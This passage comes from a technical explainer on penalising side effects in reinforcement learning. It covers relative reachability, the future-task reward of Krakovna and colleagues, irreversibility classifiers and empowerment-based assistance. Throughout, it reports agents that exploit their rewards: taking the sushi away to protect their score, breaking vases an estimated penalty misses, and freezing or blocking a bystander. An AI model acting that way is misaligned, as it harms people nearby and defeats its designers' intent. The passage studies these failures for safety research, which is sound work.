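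The definition compares rewards, however, and the reward for a task usually leaves out side effects. Suppose a robot is rewarded for delivering a box, and broken glass does not hinder it. Bisimulation then puts a room with a broken vase in the same group as one with an intact vase, so the penalty does not count the damage. A designer can require all states in a group to have the same number of intact vases, but must again know in advance that vases matter. Forming the groups also requires a model of what every action does.

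### Weights on states

Every selection rule gives some states more influence than others. A designer can also do this openly, with the weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggested. If w_s is the weight of state s and all the weights add up to 1, the penalty becomes

d_w = Σ w_s · max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The program can estimate this penalty from a sample too, by drawing each state with probability w_s and taking the plain average, as before. It should not draw the states uniformly and apply the weights afterwards. If one of a million states carries half the total weight, a uniform sample of 100 states will almost certainly miss it.

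People have to supply the weights, since a program can't tell from how the room works that one of the vases is an heirloom. Nobody can rate a billion states, so people would judge a few and a program would generalise to the rest. Judging 100 representative states would take 100 ratings, or 4,950 comparisons if people compare every pair. If only the vases matter, one number per vase is enough.

People would also need to say how much they would mind losing access to a state, rather than how much they would like to be in it. For example, people don't hope to use a fire extinguisher, but most would object if a robot made it impossible to use. A program that learned weights from how pleasant each state looks would give too little weight to states where someone is using the extinguisher.

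### Damage outside the sample

Even an unbiased sample of states can be misleading once an agent has trained on it. The estimated penalty is right on average for an action chosen before sampling. But a trained agent chooses its actions afterwards, and trial and error steers it towards actions that the sample happens to penalise too little.

Suppose a room contains a thousand vases, the program has drawn ten states at random, and the robot can save time by breaking any one vase. Ten is a realistic number, since later experiments with a penalty based on future tasks also sampled ten goals. The chance that a particular vase is broken in all ten states is 1 in 1,024. Breaking such a vase carries no penalty, because it makes none of the ten states unreachable, although the true penalty is 1/2. With a thousand vases, there is about a 62% chance that at least one can be broken without penalty, and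 a robot that tries enough vases will find it. With 100 sampled states, there is almost never such a vase, but the lowest penalty for breaking one is still only about a third.

The designer can counter this by drawing a new sample for every episode. No vase then goes without a penalty for long, and the average penalty over many episodes approaches the exact one, but the agent receives different penalties for the same action between episodes. Q-learning can average out this noise as long as the program always draws from the same set of states in the same way, but small penalties take a long time to learn. The eighth vase, for example, adds 0.004 on average, and estimating that penalty with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 250 samples of 100 states.

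If the program samples from the states the agent has visited, the average penalty itself changes as the agent explores, just as it does with a growing reachability table. No matter how often the program draws new samples, they will never include states the agent hasn't visited.

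## How can reachability be learned instead of tabulated?

Representative states reduce the number of reachabilities that the penalty needs, and the agent can train a neural network to estimate those that remain. The network takes the agent's current state and a goal state, and estimates how easily the agent can get from one to the other. It is called a *goal-conditioned value function* because reachability is the value of the current state to an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal.

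Unlike the table, a network uses the same adjustable numbers, or weights, for every pair of states. For a room with thirty vases, two small networks of the kind described below would have about 2,200 weights and take up 9 kilobytes, while the table would take up 4.6 exabytes. A network can also generalise. If nine vases have broken and never mended, it may predict the same for a tenth that the agent has not touched. But it may generalise wrongly, and its estimates are never exact.

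### A reward for future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used a network of this kind to approximate a penalty that it derived in a new way, from the tasks the agent might have to do later.

Suppose that the current task ends at some point and the agent then has to reach a goal state g, drawn at random from all states. The researchers interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so the new task begins with probability 1 − γ at each step. The agent therefore receives an extra reward of

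(1 − γ) · β · average over all g of R(actual; g)

at each step, and β times the average when the current task ends. Here β expresses how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. A robot that breaks a vase gives up its reward for every future task that needs the vase whole.

The researchers demonstrated a flaw in this reward with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, the agent can't complete any future task that involves it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. This is *interference*: the agent prevents an event it did not cause, only to improve its own score.

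To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. When the future task begins, both agents head for g, and the real agent earns its reward only once both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent n′, the reward is γ^max(n, n′). In a deterministic world, the longer journey has the lower reachability, so

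γ^max(n, n′) = min(R(actual; g), R(baseline; g))

The smaller of two numbers equals the second number minus whatever the first falls short of it by:

min(R(actual; g), R(baseline; g)) = R(baseline; g) − max(R(baseline; g) − R(actual; g), 0)

The last term is the loss that relative reachability measures. The reward, averaged over all goals, is the average reachability from the baseline state minus d, the relative reachability penalty. The agent can't influence the baseline state, so it can increase the reward only by reducing d.

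For example, if γ is 0.9 and a goal is two steps from the baseline state, the goal's baseline reachability is 0.9², or 0.81. If the agent is five steps from the goal, its reward for that goal is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, a loss of 0.22. If the agent is only one step away, it has to wait for the reference agent and still earns 0.81. It therefore gains nothing by making a goal easier to reach than it would have been. Following the baseline policy always earns the maximum future-task reward, so the agent leaves the sushi alone.

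The two methods differ in when they apply the penalty. With relative reachability, the agent receives the full penalty at every step until the episode ends, so a robot that has broken a vase can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode sooner. In the future-task method, the factor 1 − γ removes this incentive. If damage of size d occurs at step t and lasts, the discounted penalties add up to γ^t · β · d, however long the task takes.

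The equivalence also fails when outcomes are random. Suppose each agent independently has a 50% chance of reaching g in one step and otherwise never gets there. With γ at 0.9, the reachability is 0.45 for both, so the relative reachability penalty is 0. But the future-task reward is only 0.225, because it requires both agents to arrive, which happens a quarter of the time. The agent could double this to 0.45 by making its own arrival certain, which gives it a reason to interfere again. Krakovna and colleagues suggested comparing the two agents under the same random events, but did not know how to do this outside a simulation.

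### How well the learned version worked

The researchers built their estimator from two small networks. One converts the agent's state x into five numbers, and the other does the same for the goal g, each through a single hidden layer of 30 units. The estimator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products to get their *dot product*, then applies a sigmoid function to produce a value between 0 and 1. Because the two networks are separate, the estimate for getting from x to g can differ from the estimate for getting back, as it must when an action, such as breaking a vase, can't be undone.

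The networks learn from the agent's steps. Whenever the agent moves from x to y, the program draws 10 goals from a store of 100 states that the agent has encountered. For each goal, it moves the estimate for x towards γ times the best estimate available from y. When the agent encounters a state that is not in the store, that state has a 1% chance of replacing a random stored one. The penalty uses a sample of 10 future tasks.

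The tests included the Box world, the sushi belt and a room with a vase on the shortest path. The hardest were two versions of Soko-coin, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent has to collect two or three coins, with an equal number of boxes in the way. It can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them, and each such box counts as a side effect. Collecting a coin is also irreversible, because the coin disappears, so the agent can't complete the task without permanently changing the world.

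The figures below are per-episode averages over the last 1,000 episodes of training, when the agents had stopped exploring. The researchers trained 50 agents with different random seeds for each learned result and 10 for each exact one. Both future-task rows use the baseline policy.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin-2 | Soko-coin-3 | Sushi (interference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
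| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory | 0 |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.05 |

The learned version prevented most of the damage but was clearly less reliable than the exact one. It caused 12% as many side effects as an agent without a penalty in the vase room, 22% in the Box world, 27% in Soko-coin-2 and 35% in Soko-coin-3. The proportion rises as the worlds get more complex, but four small gridworlds are not enough to establish a trend. Soko-coin-3 is the only world where the network did something the exact method could not, and about one box in three still got stuck there.

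An average of 0.22 could mean that every agent ruins the box in about a fifth of its episodes, or that about a fifth of the agents ruin it every time. The published margins of error suggest the second. The margin for the Box world is ±0.06. If that is a standard error, it is about what we would expect if 11 of the 50 agents always pushed the box into the corner and the other 39 never did. The vase room fits the same pattern, with 6 bad agents out of 50. If so, a designer could train several agents, test them in a simulator and discard the bad ones, but would first have to decide what counts as damage.

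Some of the gap between the learned and exact versions may come from differences in their settings. The learned version used a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, and in Soko-coin it trained for 100,000 episodes instead of a million. For both versions, the researchers chose the largest β that still let the agent do its task, but they required the full task reward from the exact agents and only 90% of it from the learned ones.

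### Errors that do not cancel

Errors in reachability estimates don't cancel when relative reachability averages its penalty over many states, because the penalty counts only losses. Suppose the agent has not changed the reachability of a state. The true difference is 0, but the estimated difference is sometimes a little above 0 and sometimes a little below. The formula counts the positive errors and sets the negative ones to 0.

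If the error in the difference follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after this truncation is

E[max(error, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

When σ is 0.1, every unaffected state adds about 0.04 to the penalty on average. Sampling more states makes the average steadier but doesn't bring it closer to 0. Taking the smaller of two estimates in the future-task reward has the same effect, since it lowers the reward by 0.4σ.

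This bias is much smaller for large losses. If the true loss is 2σ, the truncation almost never applies, and the excess is less than 0.01σ. The false penalty therefore comes mainly from states that the agent has not harmed. It is small compared with the 0.5 that the first broken vase adds to the penalty, but it is ten times the 0.004 that the eighth adds.

The false penalty affects which route the agent prefers mainly because it varies with where the agent is. When the actual state and the baseline state are identical, the network makes the same error on both, so the difference is exactly 0. As the agent moves away from the baseline state, the two errors become less correlated and the false penalty grows. It is probably largest in unfamiliar places, where the network has had little training. If σ is 0.1 on one route and 0.125 on another, the false penalties differ by 0.01, as much as the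 true penalty for cutting off 1% of all states. The agent may then take the familiar route even if it does slightly more damage.

Averaging four networks with independent errors would halve both σ and the bias. A designer could also ignore differences below a threshold, but would then miss small losses. The 2020 experiment can't show how much the bias matters in practice, because in the four worlds that test for side effects, the published results for the learned version are identical with and without a baseline, including the margins of error, and the version without a baseline truncates nothing.

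Another error makes the penalty too small early in training. The reachability table starts at 0 for every pair of different states, but a sigmoid network with small initial weights starts at about 0.5. After a vase breaks, the state with the vase intact therefore initially appears partly reachable. Each round of updates only multiplies the estimate for an unreachable goal by γ. If the estimates for all the states involved fall at the same rate, going from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 76 rounds with γ at 0.95 and about 390 with γ at 0.99.

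### Simpler signals of irreversibility

A goal-conditioned network has to estimate reachability for every pair of states. Other methods learn less and are easier to train, but they estimate different quantities.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted to spare people from having to put things back after each attempt by a learning robot. Their agent learns one policy for the task and another for returning to the starting state. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, its value function estimates the agent's chance of getting back. The program checks this value before each action, and if it is too low, cancels the action and switches to the reset policy.

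In a simulated puck-pushing task with a robot arm, the agent eventually earned the same reward as an ordinary agent with half as many manual resets. In another simulation, a running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets. The method depends on good estimates. On the puck task, it failed with a single value network but worked with an ensemble. Eysenbach and colleagues noted that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

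The reset policy needs to learn about only one goal, returning to the starting state, so it estimates the same quantity as the unreachability penalty with that state as its baseline. It has the same weakness, which is why rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start made no difference in the Box world or Soko-coin.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a network that gives each state a single number h. They let an agent act at random and trained the network to make h rise as much as possible from each step to the next, while limiting how large the changes could become. If the agent walks back and forth, h can't rise in both directions, so it stays level. If vases break and never mend, h can rise with every breakage. The penalty for a step from s to s′ is

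β · max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

In a 7-by-7 grid with vases in about half the cells, h stayed nearly constant while the agent walked and jumped by a similar amount each time it broke a vase. The network had in effect learned to count broken vases without explicit information about them. With this penalty, the agent broke fewer vases but reached its goal less often. Some of those failures were unavoidable because vases could block every route. The penalty sets negative values to zero, as relative reachability does, but in this test the researchers ignored all changes in h below a threshold, which also removes most of the noise.

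The learned h depends on whose behaviour supplies the data. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of *kintsugi*, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery. In a recording of someone practising it, broken pots come before whole ones, so h would be higher for whole pots and the agent would be penalised for repairs. Random behaviour avoids this problem but explores complicated environments poorly. The network can also base h on anything else that changes steadily. When the researchers added a clock to the state, h rose with it, adding a constant amount to the penalty at every step.

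*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) trains a classifier to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same stretch of experience came first. If a step is easy to undo, both orders occur and the classifier can only guess. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, the classifier becomes confident, and the method treats breaking the vase as irreversible.

Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that the estimated probability of the reverse order is at least half the probability that the agent will undo the step. An estimate close to 0 therefore shows that the agent rarely goes back under its current behavior, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent couldn't. If the agent takes every action with a probability of at least ρ in every state, and it could undo the step within K moves, the estimate must be at least ρ^K/2. One Sokoban push in the paper takes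 17 moves to undo. With four equally likely actions, the bound for that push is about 3 in 100 billion, far too small for any classifier to detect. The guarantee is of little use for steps that take many moves to undo, although they found that their estimates in Sokoban matched the truth well.

The classifier can be used to penalize irreversible actions or to block them. With the penalty, an agent consistently solved all the levels in a set of 1,000 Sokoban puzzles. The test of blocking used a small world called Turf, where walking on grass ruins it but a stone path also leads to the goal. With blocking, the agent learned the task more slowly but did not spoil any grass during training. However, the classifier had learned from an agent that moved at random, which must have spoiled some grass. Turf also doesn't test whether the method can tell necessary damage from unnecessary damage, because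 the stone path makes all the damage avoidable.

The signals respond differently when a robot that has already broken one vase breaks another.

| Learned signal | What it estimates | Penalty for the second vase |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned network | How well the agent can reach any given goal | Half as large as for the first |
| Reset policy | The chance of returning to the starting state | None, since the start is already out of reach |
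| Arrow of time | How late a state tends to occur in the recorded behaviour | About the same as for the first |
| Order classifier | Which of two observations comes first | About the same as for the first |

On this test, the arrow of time and the order classifier do better than relative reachability, and neither needs a model of what would have happened without the agent. But without that model, they can't separate changes the agent caused from changes it didn't. If a person eats the sushi, that step is also irreversible, and an agent penalized for it has a reason to take the dish away.

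Later work has mostly used such signals to help robots learn without manual resets. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when the agent has reached a state it can't recover from. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the order classifier because it compares only observations that are close together in time and applies one threshold to every situation. The paper proposes estimating reversibility directly from experience and adding an explicit way to roll back mistakes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark that varies how reversible the environment is.

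### Goal-reaching networks since 2020

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to reach goals, whereas most reinforcement learning uses two to five. They used *contrastive* learning, in which a network learns to distinguish the state that followed a given action from states in other recordings. In simulated walking, navigation and manipulation tasks, deeper networks performed between 2 and 50 times as well as those with four layers. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, a simulated humanoid threw itself towards its goal, with 16 it walked there, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

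Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that contrastive learning recovers distances for the behaviour in the data, which need not be the best possible behaviour. This is a drawback for a side-effect penalty, because it would treat a broken vase as beyond repair if the robot could glue it together but had never done so.

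*Quasimetric* methods come closer to the definition of reachability. A quasimetric is a distance that can differ by direction but still satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from x to z never takes longer than going through y. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) proved that the best possible values for reaching goals always have this structure, and that every quasimetric describes such values in some environment. For reachability in a deterministic world, the triangle inequality becomes R(x; z) ≥ R(x; y) · R(y; z), which is the rule behind the reachability table's updates, and a quasimetric network satisfies it automatically.

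The training rule also suits irreversible damage. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the rule as limiting the distance across each observed step to that step's cost and otherwise pushing states as far apart as possible. If the data contain no step from a broken vase towards a whole one, nothing limits the distance from the broken state to the whole one. As with the table, damage therefore looks permanent until the data include a repair.

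Zheng and colleagues combined a quasimetric network with updates that span many steps. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, and it also worked on a real robot arm that learned from recorded camera images. The method still depends partly on past behaviour, since they proved only that the new policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data, and only in a small world where the data cover every action in every state.

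Wang et al. and Zheng et al. measure how well agents reach the goals they receive, and neither group proposes a side-effect penalty. Good results don't guarantee accurate reachabilities, because a network only has to rank the alternatives correctly to choose an action, whereas the penalty uses the size of each estimate. Success rates also reveal little about unreachable goals, because every agent fails to reach those, whatever its network predicts. A network that gives restoring a smashed vase a reachability of 0.5 could still score well on goal-reaching, but a penalty that relied on it would miss half of the loss.

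## Can empowerment do the work of a reachability measure?

A learned reachability network must estimate how well the agent can reach each of many goals. *Empowerment* is a single number for each state that measures how much control the agent has over its future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a motive for agents without a particular task.

### Measuring control in bits

Suppose the agent is about to take n actions. Let A be the sequence of actions and S′ the state in which it ends. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the choice of actions can carry about the end state, which engineers call the *capacity* of the channel from A to S′:

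E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here p(A) is a probability distribution over action sequences and I is the *mutual information*. H(S′) is the entropy of the end state, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about that state without knowing the agent's actions. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the actions. Empowerment is therefore high when the agent can end up in many different states and its actions determine which one.

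In a deterministic world, the actions determine the end state, so the second term is 0. The first term is largest when all possible end states are equally likely, so an agent that can reach K end states has an empowerment of log₂ K bits, or 3 bits for eight states. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) points out that an agent maximising empowerment in such a world moves to wherever it can reach the most states within the given number of steps.

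Noise reduces empowerment. If the agent has two actions and each produces the intended result 90% of the time and the other result 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If both results are equally likely whatever the agent does, its empowerment is 0.

The distribution p(A) serves only to measure the agent's control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that even an agent driven by empowerment does not choose its actions from this distribution.

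The standard exact method for computing empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability and calculates the resulting probability of each end state. It then raises the probability of the sequences whose results differ most from this overall distribution and lowers the probability of the others. It repeats these steps until the probabilities settle.

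An agent with five actions has 9,765,625 possible sequences of ten steps, and each further step multiplies that number by five. With 1,000 possible end states, the table of outcomes needed to measure one state's empowerment has almost ten billion entries and takes up 39 gigabytes. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as too computationally demanding for a robot to run while operating.

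Many of these sequences end in the same state. If the five actions are the four moves on an open grid and standing still, all 9,765,625 sequences end in just 221 cells. In a deterministic world, a program can search outwards from the current state and count the end states directly, which gives an empowerment of 7.8 bits here. But this doesn't help in a room with thirty vases, where there are about a billion combinations of broken and intact vases to count.

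In continuous worlds, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) simplifies the calculation by treating the end state as a linear response to the agent's actions plus sensor noise, so that a standard formula gives the capacity. This approximation suits smooth movement better than breakage. If the robot's current course passes a vase at a distance, slightly different actions would still leave the vase intact, so the approximation doesn't capture the robot's ability to break it.

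### Learning options by predicting them

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra developed a method that needs neither a list of action sequences nor a model of the environment. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), they measured the information between the end state and an *option*, a policy that stops at some point, such as "go to the window and stop". If Ω is the option, the mutual information is

I(Ω; S′) = H(Ω) − H(Ω | S′)

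The second term depends on how likely each option is to have led to a given end state, which is hard to calculate. Mohamed and Rezende had shown in 2015 how to replace this probability with the prediction q of a neural network, and Gregor and colleagues used the same bound:

I(Ω; S′) ≥ H(Ω) + E[log₂ q(Ω | S′)]

The two sides are equal when q is a perfect predictor, and any error in q makes the right side smaller. A program can therefore raise the right side without overstating how much control the options provide.

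For example, suppose an agent picks one of four options at random, so H(Ω) is 2 bits. If each option leads to a different room, a trained network can predict the option from the room with certainty, so log₂ q is 0 and the total is 2 bits. If two options lead to one room and two lead to another, the best prediction gives each of the two possible options a probability of 1/2. Then log₂ q is −1 and the total is 1 bit, which is the correct value for a choice between two rooms.

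*Variational intrinsic control* trains the options and the predictor together:

1. The program draws an option, for instance a number from 1 to 30.
2. The agent follows its policy for that number until the option ends.
3. The predictor looks at the end state and assigns a probability to each number.
4. The agent earns log q − log p, where q is the probability assigned to the number it was following and p is the probability of drawing that number.
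5. The program trains the predictor on the correct number and the policy on the reward.

With 30 equally likely options, a confident correct prediction earns log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, and a prediction no better than chance earns 0. The average reward is also an estimate of empowerment, and it can only be high if different options lead to recognisably different states. Gregor and colleagues tried this on a grid where a random push followed a fifth of the moves. After training, the 30 options led to 30 different parts of the grid.

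An option can react to what happens along the way, which a fixed sequence of actions can't do. This makes a large difference in noisy environments. Gregor and colleagues compared the two in a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, with random pushes and 25 steps per attempt. The agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 end states with fixed sequences and 45.9 when it could react.

Another grid had a safe corridor beside a square where a wrong step trapped the agent. When empowerment was measured with fixed action sequences, it was highest in the corridor, although an agent that adjusted its actions as it went could move freely around the square. Reachability is defined over policies, so it already assumes an agent that reacts. An empowerment measure must assume the same to be a fair substitute.

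The first version of the method worked with 30 options and a linear function, but failed when Gregor and colleagues switched to neural networks. Training the policy and the reward in alternating periods fixed this. The method also explored poorly. When the agent reaches a new state, the predictor has not been trained on it and probably predicts the wrong option, so the agent gets little reward and learns to avoid that state. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of later methods, describes the reward as a noisy signal that makes training unstable.

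A second version drops the numbered options. Its predictor estimates each action along the way from the agent's final state. The agent could reach the equivalent of about 403 end states in the four rooms without random pushes, and about 1,200 in 15 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with three blocks to push. It learned to walk to different places before it learned to move the blocks. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that this version's reward is biased when outcomes are random, so training can settle on an inferior set of options.

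One of the experiments is relevant to the problem of a robot whose camera never records the same image twice. The agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit by one. After each action, the program showed a randomly chosen picture of the resulting digits. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of pictures but only 100 pairs of digits, and the agent's estimated control corresponded to 99.5 states. It had learned to ignore differences in handwriting because it could not control them. Unlike similarity-based reachability, this method did not require anyone to choose a distance between images.

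### Options as a source of representative states

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the 2019 revision of Krakovna and colleagues' first paper, suggested that an agent could learn policies for reaching distinct states much as Gregor and colleagues' agents did.

They didn't work out the details, but one could train 30 options and treat the state where each one usually ends as a representative state. A program with a model of the environment would run each option's policy from the actual state and from the baseline state, and compare how reliably and how quickly the policy reaches that option's end state. This would deal with two obstacles, because the options supply both the representative states and a way to estimate their reachability.

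The chosen states could still be poor for detecting damage. Options only have to be distinguishable, and the easiest way to make 30 options distinguishable is to end them in 30 different places. Suppose all 30 options leave the vases intact. If each target is a complete state, the first broken vase puts all 30 out of reach, and the "what the hell effect" returns in full. If a target instead includes every state in which the predictor recognises the option, the predictor may rely only on the robot's position. In that case, the robot can smash every vase and still reach all 30 places, so the penalty stays at 0.

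The experiment with the blocks is mildly encouraging, because the agent went beyond walking once it had learned to walk. But even 1,200 end states are a small part of that world. If the blocks are interchangeable, a 6-by-6 grid has about 236,000 arrangements of three blocks and an agent, although 15 steps are not enough to reach all of them. States that take a long time to reach would also be missing. In the first grid experiment, each option had a 5% chance of ending at each step, so it lasted about 20 steps on average.

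A learned policy may also fail for reasons unrelated to damage. Reachability depends on what the best possible policy could do, but an option's policy has been trained only from certain starting states. If the robot moves a chair and the policy was never trained on the new arrangement, its failure looks like a loss of reachability.

Training is also a problem because an option that ends with a broken vase is easy to recognise and so earns a good reward. The agent would break vases to learn that it can, so it would have to learn the options in a simulator.

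Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 learned penalty did not use options, so its results do not show whether options would make good representative states.

### A loss of empowerment as the penalty

Could a designer do without representative states and use empowerment itself? Rewarding the agent for high empowerment would discourage it from breaking things, but Krakovna and colleagues objected that it would also encourage interference, such as taking the sushi away from the person about to eat it. They considered penalising a fall in empowerment relative to the baseline state instead:

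d_E = max(E(baseline) − E(actual), 0)

The comparison with the baseline again removes the agent's reason to save the sushi.

In the room of vases, this penalty has an advantage over relative reachability because it counts every broken vase equally. With n vases and enough time to break them all, the robot can reach 2ⁿ states, so its empowerment is log₂ 2ⁿ = n bits. After it breaks k vases, n − k bits are left, so each breakage lowers empowerment by one bit. With relative reachability, each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before.

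The advantage depends on how many steps ahead empowerment is calculated. Suppose there are thirty vases and the robot can break one per step. With a limit of five steps, breaking the first vase lowers empowerment by 0.25 bits and breaking the twenty-fifth lowers it by 0.98.

A learned estimate with a fixed number of options has a worse problem, because the number of options caps it. With thirty options, the estimate cannot exceed about 4.9 bits. After 25 of the thirty vases are broken, the other five can still be left in 32 different combinations of broken and intact. That is enough for every option to lead to its own end state, so the estimated empowerment need not fall until the twenty-sixth vase breaks.

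Krakovna and colleagues rejected the penalty for another reason. Empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. Suppose the agent can reach eight states from the baseline state, then destroys one thing and creates another, which makes one of the eight unreachable and adds a new one. Its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, before and after, so the penalty is 0. With only these nine states in the environment, the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 1/9. If all eight states are replaced with new ones, making sixteen in total, the relative reachability penalty rises to 1/2 and the empowerment penalty is still 0. Their example was an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase.

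The agent can offset a loss of empowerment without replacing one object with another. If it smashes a vase and then finds a working light switch, it loses one bit and gains another. Relative reachability prevents this by applying the "max" to each state separately, whereas d_E applies it to the difference between two totals, in which the gain has already offset the loss.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of the size of an effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an agent with a button that can cut off the electricity to a great many homes. Choosing whether to press it gives the agent only one bit of control, the same as choosing whether to break a vase. If the agent cuts the power and then disables the button, the empowerment penalty is no larger than for breaking the vase.

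Relative reachability has the same weakness, but a designer can correct it by giving extra weight to states in which the homes have electricity. Empowerment has no separate term for each state, so a designer can't weight states this way. A designer could leave some features out of the description of the end state or describe others in more detail, but this would only change how many end states the program counts.

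### Whose options?

So far, both measures concern what the agent can do. Suppose a robot locks a person in a room and keeps the key. The robot can unlock the door at any time, so it can still reach every state, and the relative reachability penalty is 0 without discounting. But the person has lost almost all control over what happens next.

Some researchers have therefore tried to build assistants that protect or increase people's empowerment. Such an assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants, since more control is useful for most purposes. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) proposed adding human empowerment to an assistant's reward. It used the variety of final states the person could reach as a stand-in for the channel capacity, according to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra,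 Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026).

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviour. A network can learn it from examples by contrastive training, which makes the method practical for larger environments. But effective empowerment can miss options that the person has but doesn't use. If a person always walks straight to the kitchen, their actions are predictable and carry no information, so their effective empowerment is 0 even if every door in the house is open.

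### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code to programmers as they work. Such assistants often write a long passage based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, and the programmer then has to fix it. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

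The assistant was trained on existing programs, without any ratings from people. The training procedure picks a random point in a program and measures how predictable the continuation is to a language model. It then selects the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to suggest it. The programs were another language model's attempts at 4,138 competitive programming problems.

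Ellis and colleagues estimated the entropy of the programmer's next piece of text from the probability a language model assigned to it. This estimate is only loosely linked to empowerment. Text can't carry more information about the future than its entropy, so the estimate gives a rough upper limit on empowerment over a single step, and predictable text must carry little information. But unpredictable text may not matter either. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

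The assistant did well in tests. Ellis and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B-it, a language model, play the programmer on 554 problems. When the assistant was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new training more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried this assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, for 15 minutes each and without knowing which was which.

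| | Trained to empower | Untrained, short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 of 18 participants, and all the participants were solving one of two short coding problems. The study shows that the method produces a less intrusive assistant. It did not test for side effects, such as an agent deleting files the programmer needs.

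### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's control may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 5-by-5 gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears elsewhere once reached, and boxes can block their way. The assistants were small agents trained by reinforcement learning, not language models.

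Some assistants learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Neither kind received a reward or penalty for what happened to the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability and recorded how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

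| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two kinds of assistant are statistically significant only in the last two rows. The percentages measure how often the bystander lost control, not how much control it lost. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so when the bystander moved near the user.

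Yang and colleagues suspect that goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistants had less reason to do this because the calculation of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander moved at random.

These results depend partly on using a random assistant as the baseline. In some layouts, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant learns to leave the box where it is. This counts as a loss for the bystander because a random assistant would sometimes move the box, but it wouldn't count as one if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing.

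Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result. Someone also has to decide how much each person's control should count, and the assistant needs information about what actions every bystander can take.

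### From control back to goals

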